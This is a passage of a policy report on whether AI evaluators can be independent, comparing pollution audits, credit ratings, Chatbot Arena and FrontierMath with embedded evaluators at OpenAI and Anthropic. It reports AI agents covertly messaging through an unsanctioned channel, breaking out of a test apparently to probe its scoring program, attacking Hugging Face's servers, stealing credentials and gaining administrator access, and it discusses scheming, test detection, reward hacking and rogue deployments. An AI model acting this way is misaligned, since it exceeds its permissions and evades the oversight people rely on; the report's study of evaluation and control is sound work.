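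The four parts of the Gujarat reform probably also depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can pocket the extra money or share it with the factory. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work even with some re-checks. The Gujarat reform therefore doesn't prove that central funding works on its own, because central funding was only one of its four parts.

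The regulator adopted most of the reforms. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and academic re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the regulator's new guidelines require random assignment. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over time if re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

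AI evaluations would be harder to re-check than chimney emissions, for which the auditor and the college sampled the same chimney with the same technology and the law set a numerical limit. Two AI evaluators may use different tests and disagree about what counts as dangerous, so a difference between their results would not show that either had been lenient. Re-checking would work best for narrow questions, such as how often a given model completes a given set of tasks.

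### Enron and the credit rating agencies

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a private non-profit body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The Act also restricted the other services auditors could sell their clients. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but it did not. Companies still hire and pay the firms that audit them.

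Credit ratings provide much more data than Enron, which is a single case that people remember because it ended so badly. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, three agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) rated most of the securities that banks made by pooling mortgages and other loans. A bank divided the income from a pool into slices called tranches and sold them to investors. Some investors, such as pension funds, faced limits on buying securities without a high rating, so the bank needed good ratings to sell its tranches. The bank, known as the issuer, chose the agency and paid it.

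An issuer that paid for its own rating could shop for one by asking several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hiring the most generous. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* describes testimony by Jerome Fons, a former manager at Moody's, who blamed much of the ratings' failure on rating shopping and payment by issuers. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had held the top rating, AAA.

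Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for signs of ratings shopping in about 28,000 tranches. If an issuer had used only the most generous agency, its tranche would have one rating, and that rating would be more likely to prove too high. After adjusting for the year and type of each tranche, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. The result depends on this adjustment. Without it, the pattern reverses, with agencies downgrading 13% of tranches with one rating and 22% of those with three. The adjustment is reasonable, since complicated securities may need more ratings and also fail more often.

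Simple shopping also can't explain most of the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made from pools of other debts. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, which shopping alone doesn't easily explain. Griffin and colleagues also found that an agency would raise a rating above the level its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. Later downgrades reflected these adjustments, which suggests that the adjustments had made the ratings less accurate.

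Griffin and colleagues use the term "catering" for a rating agency relaxing its standards to keep an issuer from taking its business elsewhere. The issuer may then never have to switch agencies. If agencies cater, requiring two ratings for every security would achieve little, since both agencies could relax their standards together.

Two other comparisons suggest that business influenced ratings. Efing and Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after allowing for many measures of risk. This advantage was largest just before the crisis and for securities backed by the worst loans. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

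Honest mistakes mattered too. The agencies' models underestimated how many borrowers might default at the same time. For securities backed by company debt, Standard & Poor's assumed that defaults in different industries were unconnected. Such mistakes can happen without a conflict of interest, but they do more harm when issuers can choose their agency, because issuers will tend to seek out the one whose mistake favours them.

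### How shopping turns honest errors into passes

Suppose an AI assessor wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in five. If the developer has to accept the first assessor's verdict, its unsafe model passes 20% of the time. If it can try four assessors and show only the best result, it fails to get a pass only when all four notice the problem. Each notices it 80% of the time, so the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The developer gets a pass in the other 59% of cases, even though every assessor is honest.

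Shopping for an assessor also makes a pass less informative to customers. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and each assessor independently passes 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. If each model is assessed once, about 18% of the models that pass are unsafe. If developers can try up to four assessors, nearly every safe model passes, but so do 59% of the unsafe ones, and the unsafe share of the models that pass doubles to about 37%.

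These figures assume that the assessors' errors are independent. If all four use the same flawed test, they will reach the same result, and a developer gains nothing by trying another assessor. If a shared flaw causes half of each assessor's errors and the rest are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 44%.

The credit rating agencies were far from independent in this sense. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that Standard & Poor's and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81% of the tranches that both rated, so shopping for ratings may have gained issuers less than the simple calculation suggests. But this agreement doesn't show that the ratings were right, because the agencies may have agreed partly by matching each other's leniency.

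A developer can get the same advantage from a single assessor by submitting four versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, allowed something very similar.

### Private scores on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators, now known as LMArena, use the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The site began in 2023 as an academic project, and its ranking of AI models became one of the most influential. The ranking measures which answers people prefer rather than safety, but its history shows what can happen when developers decide which results to publish.

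*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten versions between January and March 2025. The small developer Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

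Private testing inflates scores when a developer tests several versions and publishes only the highest score. Any score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so even if the versions are equally good, the highest of their scores will on average be higher than the score of any one version. Readers take the published score for an ordinary one.

Singh and colleagues tested whether this happened in practice by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that published only the higher score from either pair would have gained several places.

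These tests show that the effect exists but don't measure its size well. Each involved only two submissions, and the margin of error on the scores of the identical copies was around 20 points, larger than the gap between them. The paper's simulation figures also conflict, with one passage putting the gain at about 100 points for ten versions and another at about 50 points for 20. Some of the gain from testing different versions may be real, because a developer can release the version that people actually liked best. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

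The largest developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data from the contests and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This was partly because the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a Reka model.

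Arena data can help a developer train a model to do well on the test. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

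Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had complained to the operators about how rarely its own model appeared. They disclosed this, and the team also included researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other universities. LMArena disputed the paper's analysis, saying that it invited every developer to submit more models and that one developer's decision to run more tests did not mean the site treated another unfairly.

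That reply answers part of the complaint about fairness between developers, if all of them knew about private testing, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection. If every developer could test 27 versions and publish the best, the contest would be fairer, but every score would be too high, and developers that could afford more versions would still have an advantage.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

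FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, built with outside mathematicians to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

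Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3's results. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers. Its contract allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

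A contractor objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The contractor believed most contributors expected Epoch AI to keep the questions and answers fully private and to be the only organisation running the test. Some might have refused to take part if they had known who would own their work.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted mistakes and said Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no evidence here that OpenAI broke this promise, but a verbal promise is hard for outsiders to check. A developer could also benefit from the answers without training on them, for example by comparing several versions of a model and announcing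 the one that scored best.

The 50 reserved problems offer better protection because Epoch AI can use them to test OpenAI's models against solutions that no developer has seen. The set was not yet complete at the time of o3's first result, so it was more useful for later models. A test of 50 problems is also imprecise, since luck alone could easily move a score of 25% up or down by six percentage points.

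Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. These changes address the secrecy, but OpenAI still owned the problems it had commissioned and had by then ordered a harder set. In Epoch AI's defence, good problems are expensive to write, and it had approached several other possible funders. A benchmark with a disclosed sponsor may be better than no benchmark, as long as readers can take the sponsor into account.

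The table applies the five questions to Gujarat's reformed audits, to credit ratings and to the two AI cases.

| Question | Gujarat, new rules | Credit ratings before 2008 | Chatbot Arena | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Government | Each rating agency | The operators, though users' votes decide the scores | Epoch AI and its mathematicians |
| Who pays and chooses the assessor? | A central pool pays; a random draw chooses | The issuer | Developers choose whether to submit models | OpenAI paid for the benchmark; Epoch AI can test any model |
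| Who controls access? | The factory, which risks closure if it submits no audit | The issuer, which supplies details of the loans | The developer, which supplies the model | Each developer for its models; OpenAI for the problems |
| Who decides what to publish? | The auditor reports to the factory and the regulator | The issuer can leave an unfavourable preliminary rating unused | The operators, but some developers could withhold private scores | Epoch AI for its results; OpenAI had to approve disclosure of its own role |
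| Who can impose a penalty? | The regulator | Nobody directly, though a low rating reduces demand | Nobody | Nobody |

### Choosing assessors at random

Random assignment prevents developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. It also lets an assessor report bad results without losing the next contract. But it would be harder to arrange for AI than for pollution. 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer's systems behave.

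Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client, as in financial auditing. An AI evaluator could serve for three years, for example, with neither side able to end the arrangement early. This would preserve the evaluator's knowledge of the developer and remove the threat of dismissal.

Choosing assessors at random would achieve little if developers controlled the list of eligible assessors, as they might if the planned Standards Authority certified those assessors. A state that licenses assessors has to decide who controls the list as well as who chooses from it.

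### Paying through a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would both choose and pay assessors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, rotate assessors between companies and give the assessors a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding.

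If developers paid into a shared fund that hired the assessors, no developer could punish an assessor by withholding a fee. But the fund would still depend on developers if contributions were voluntary. Suppose five developers each provide a fifth of its budget, and one leaves after a critical report. The others would have to pay more or the fund would have to cut its work. Knowing this, the fund's managers might choose a more lenient assessor next time. A compulsory levy would solve this problem, but only a government can impose one.

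The Gujarat experiment doesn't test this risk, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and the factories paid nothing into it. Nuclear operators do pay jointly for INPO's demanding inspections, but a federal regulator and an insurer back INPO, and an AI fund might have neither.

Public money would remove developers' direct influence over assessors' budgets, but assessors would then depend on politicians, whom developers also lobby. A government may also provide too little, as some members of the Authority's working group fear has happened with CAISI. Donations, on which METR largely relies, avoid both kinds of dependence, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field. If a legislature fixed a levy for several years at a time, companies and ministers would find it harder to threaten assessors' funding.

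None of these arrangements gives an assessor a reason to be accurate. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that ratings are inflated because issuers can shop around for them, but argues that ending payment by issuers would not by itself make ratings more accurate. He suggests that revenue from investors might help. An assessor with a guaranteed income can be unbiased but careless, which is a good argument for copying Gujarat's re-checks and its pay for accuracy as well as its central pool.

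### Publishing every result

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would remove most of the benefit of shopping. In the earlier example, a customer who saw all four verdicts on an unsafe model would usually see three or four failures. If the assessors' errors were independent, all four would wrongly pass the model only once in 625 cases.

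The drawback is that developers might test less. A company has good reason to test an unfinished model in private so it can find and fix faults, but it may put this off if every early failure draws press coverage. One compromise would let developers run as many private tests as they like, but require them to announce in advance which test will count and to publish its result, whatever it is. Evaluators could withhold details that would help someone misuse the model and still publish the verdict.

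The timing of payment can also help. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An agency that is paid whether or not the issuer likes the rating has less to lose by being strict, although it may still worry about getting the next contract.

### Jobs and shares

Even if a public fund paid for every test, assessors could still have a financial reason to please developers. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may later take jobs at the companies they have evaluated. Suppose a senior evaluator earns $200,000 a year and a developer would pay $800,000. The evaluator could gain $600,000 a year by staying on good terms with that developer.

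Legislators could require evaluators to wait between assessing a company and working for it. Six months would do little to offset the large incentive of a future job there, while five years might drive good people away from evaluation, because developers are the main other employers of people with their skills. A narrower rule could ban evaluators for two years from joining any developer they had personally assessed, but leave them free to join others.

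Share ownership needs a separate rule. Some evaluators still own shares in AI companies they used to work for and can't yet sell them. The rule would have to bar these evaluators from assessing their former employer and its competitors, since someone with shares in OpenAI could also profit from a harsh report on Anthropic.

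## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on the developer for access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about as much access as an employee. The terms OpenAI published two months later fell well short of that promise.

### Five evaluators and their funding

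METR, Beth Barnes's non-profit, tests AI models and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe. It relies largely on donations and reportedly has $71 million in funding commitments. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR takes no payment from AI companies, apart from some free computing power for its work on their products. METR has disclosed that the free computing power and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

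Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. It also promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, which AI developers might want to buy. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, investigates AI incidents and builds tools for analysing AI agents' behaviour. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce wrote that neither it nor its staff would accept payment for the work, though OpenAI would cover computing costs and provide devices and desks.

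Goodfire is a commercial company that studies the internal workings of models, a field called interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its owners know that OpenAI, the company Goodfire is assessing, might make another offer.

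SecureBio, a non-profit, tests what AI models can do in biology because a model might help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days with its Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and then got only four days.

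Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power. If SecureBio had refused to assess Astra in only four days, OpenAI could have released the model without SecureBio's assessment, and SecureBio would have learned nothing about it.

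### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic had been showing METR confidential material for about a year before it promised embedded evaluators. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. For that review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR also sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees.

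In February 2026 Anthropic published a wider risk report. One section argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support the section's conclusion. METR later published an updated review alongside the original and explained how the two differed. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists the private evidence METR drew on from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report.

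This is the best evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer's goodwill and still publish a finding the developer won't like. It is only one case, and METR's criticism of an argument for low risk doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic had written or chosen most of the material METR reviewed. A reviewer who works from a company's documents can find gaps in its reasoning, but will probably miss a problem that nobody wrote down.

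METR had a broader view in its study of four developers, which covered February and March 2026. It examined whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments", in which a model runs inside its developer's systems without permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Around the same time, a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

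### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders the different job of finding out what had already gone wrong. OpenAI let in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They spent two days on site at first and returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

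The investigations in August revealed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel they had found, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has challenged OpenAI's corporate restructuring, they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code, and agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

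METR also looked at why the agents broke out of the test, and reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. A company that assumed theft would have secured the answers and might have left the agents with the same motive to break out of the next test. OpenAI published its own account of the incident and could presumably have reached this conclusion alone, but readers would then have had only OpenAI's word for it.

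Three people could not read all the evidence in six days. If each had read one message every 30 seconds for eight hours a day, they would have covered about 17,000 of the 70,000 messages. The investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones fairly concluded that the study was not exactly complete, though it could do so partly because the investigators had been candid about their methods.

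### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) used the Hugging Face attack to argue that external evaluators start testing too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. The problem behind the attack had arisen much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

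Apollo gave several other reasons. A developer uses its models internally long before it sells them, and a misaligned model could do serious damage then, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Safety also depends on what the company does, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, and evaluators who can read training records have evidence beyond the test results.

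Apollo was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it made this case, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is still a good one. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI's earlier description of outside assessments, was mainly about evaluating frontier models to check claims about their capabilities and safeguards. That kind of testing seems unlikely to have revealed 1,200 agents using a hidden message board.

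Anthropic moved first, announcing in mid-September that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with employee-like access. NPR described this as the field's first embedded third-party evaluation, but noted that Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. Accenture therefore has some incentive not to find those tools unsafe, much as Arthur Andersen had an incentive not to scrutinize Enron too closely. Neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict.

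Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI chose assessors with weaker commercial ties than Accenture's, at least for the two non-profits, but gave them less access.

### What OpenAI opened up

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a separate task.

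Of the outside evaluators whose dates are published, Apollo Research has the longest stay. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has made four claims for Apollo to check: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

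METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed to a broader test of the monitors but have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. To Zvi, this looks a lot like contract work. A company that helps fix a system is badly placed to assess it independently for the public, though the work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

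The assessors can see much more than customers can. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what it may give them access to, depending on the task: source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Apollo can send its own questions to these checkpoints and see which behaviour the training rewarded. Transluce can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

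OpenAI sets the limits of this access. It restricts Apollo to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI can also withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will publicly report its requests, OpenAI's refusals and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

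### Who may talk, and what may be published

Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Suppose that 200 people work on a model and five of them know that one of its safety monitors keeps failing. If OpenAI picked 20 of the 200 at random and approved them to talk to Apollo, the chance that none of the five was on the list would be about 59%. Managers who chose the 20 themselves could miss all five without meaning any harm, by picking senior people used to dealing with outsiders. If anyone could talk to Apollo in private, Apollo could learn of the failure from just one of the five.

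Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories. But if an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend, and Apollo has no access to the logs, OpenAI can keep that fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

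Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI will see it in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other private information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the report would have to omit a finding that such a model deceived its testers. This is the most serious restriction, because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on what happens before a model is released.

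The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. This means people outside OpenAI's management will see the results on internal models. The public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

Apollo calls its right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency". It can warn readers that a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see, though it can't tell them what a redacted passage contained. Readers who knew that OpenAI had refused most of an assessor's requests could judge how far to trust a clean report.

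### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has not delivered employee-like access, as its assessors' own documents show. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators of unreleased models ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual assignment was narrower than its proposal.

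Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and thought that only two could interview staff. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called METR's assignment extremely narrow. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could give each assessor different terms.

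Zvi welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors, but he pointed out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be the programme's largest gap. In this report's terms, OpenAI has commissioned several evaluations but no audit. For example, Apollo could find that a model didn't try to subvert its controls without anyone checking whether OpenAI ran the tests it had promised to run before letting employees use the model.

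OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list and had a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

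Starting small is reasonable because Slack contains trade secrets and private remarks unrelated to safety, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. But these concerns were already known in September, when Altman made the promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That work will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions than its November announcement.

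The episode doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because OpenAI narrowed a promise that no law required it to make, and outsiders can still see more than they could a year earlier. But it shows how much a developer can control when it can choose whether to grant access.

### The dismissed researchers

On 1 October it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures, according to Mediafax, citing the news agency AFP (*Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*).

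The three fired OpenAI researchers denied breaking company policy or sharing confidential data, according to Elbadil's *باحثو OpenAI المفصولون ينكرون المخالفات ويحذرون من تقييد النقاش*. Korbak believed he had followed professional norms in working with outside evaluators. The researchers said the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and people had to work out the rules as they went along. They also said Balesni, who had been working on ways to keep models' reasoning readable, had removed every sensitive detail before sharing anything outside the company.

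Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had permission to use the account for recruitment and had repeatedly asked the company to remove that permission. She said she opened the message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that information was mishandled, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing it with an outside organisation. A research leader told staff in a memo that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also referred to a further breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned, but did not publicly describe it, according to Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. An employer may have legal reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal. Zvi reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly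 because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence about these three cases.

In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise on embedded auditors, preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning, and let its safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. They also wanted clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

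The dismissals matter to the embedded programme whichever side is right. An employee considering whether to tell Apollo about a failed monitor now knows that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. If the rules are unclear, the safest course is to say nothing, so publishing them would help in either case.

### The British and American institutes

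The US government tests AI through CAISI, and the British government does so through the AI Security Institute, part of its technology department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs a developer's fees or a donor's approval.

But CAISI and UK AISI have both relied on voluntary access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI described itself as one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with them. CAISI also had an agreement with Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

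Hatheway argues that CAISI isn't independent of the industry, because it works by agreement with developers and calls itself their "primary point of contact" in government. This relationship could let developers influence CAISI, but it doesn't show that any test was lenient, and Hatheway accepts that CAISI's security testing may be rigorous. She also objects to CAISI's scope, which centers on national security, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and largely leaves out privacy and the reliability of information.

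A government institute probably has more bargaining power than METR, because a developer that refuses to work with one has to consider public contracts and future laws. CAISI has more than its British counterpart, since most of the leading developers are American, but it is also more exposed to American politics. The Trump administration reorganised CAISI and dropped the word "safety" from its name. In May 2026 the administration considered having intelligence and security officials review new models instead, though such a review would not necessarily have stopped a release.

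### Dependence on money and dependence on access

The table applies the five questions to METR's reviews of Anthropic, to the pilots at OpenAI whose terms are best documented, and to the two government institutes.

| Question | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | No common standard; METR judges Anthropic's own argument | No common standard; assessors choose methods within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Each institute designs its own tests |
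| Who pays and chooses the assessor? | METR takes no fee; Anthropic agrees to the review | OpenAI chose both; Transluce takes no fee | Taxpayers pay; developers agree to take part |
| Who controls access? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each developer |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR, with limits on confidential material | The assessors, after OpenAI asks for redactions | Depends on the agreement |
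| Who can impose a penalty? | Nobody | Nobody, though Transluce can go to a board committee | Not the institutes |

Payment arrangements differ across these cases, but the developer controls access in all of them. The remedies in the previous section, such as a common fund or random assignment, would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with a fee, but not from approving the wrong 20 employees or handing over the less troubling half of its test results. In Gujarat, a factory had to let the auditor in because it risked closure if it submitted no audit, whereas an AI developer can turn an evaluator away and keep selling its model.

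Losing access can also reduce an evaluator's funding later. METR's donors give partly because it can examine models that nobody else outside the companies has seen. If the largest developers shut it out after a harsh report, METR could keep paying its staff for some time, but it would have less to offer new donors.

Anthropic has promised Accenture employee-like access, which would let Accenture find things that METR can't, but Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. It is hard to say whether a commercial conflict is worse than narrow access. An assessor with a conflict may play down a problem it sees, while one with narrow access may never see it. Readers have a better chance of spotting narrow access, provided the assessor can publish the terms of its access, as Transluce did.

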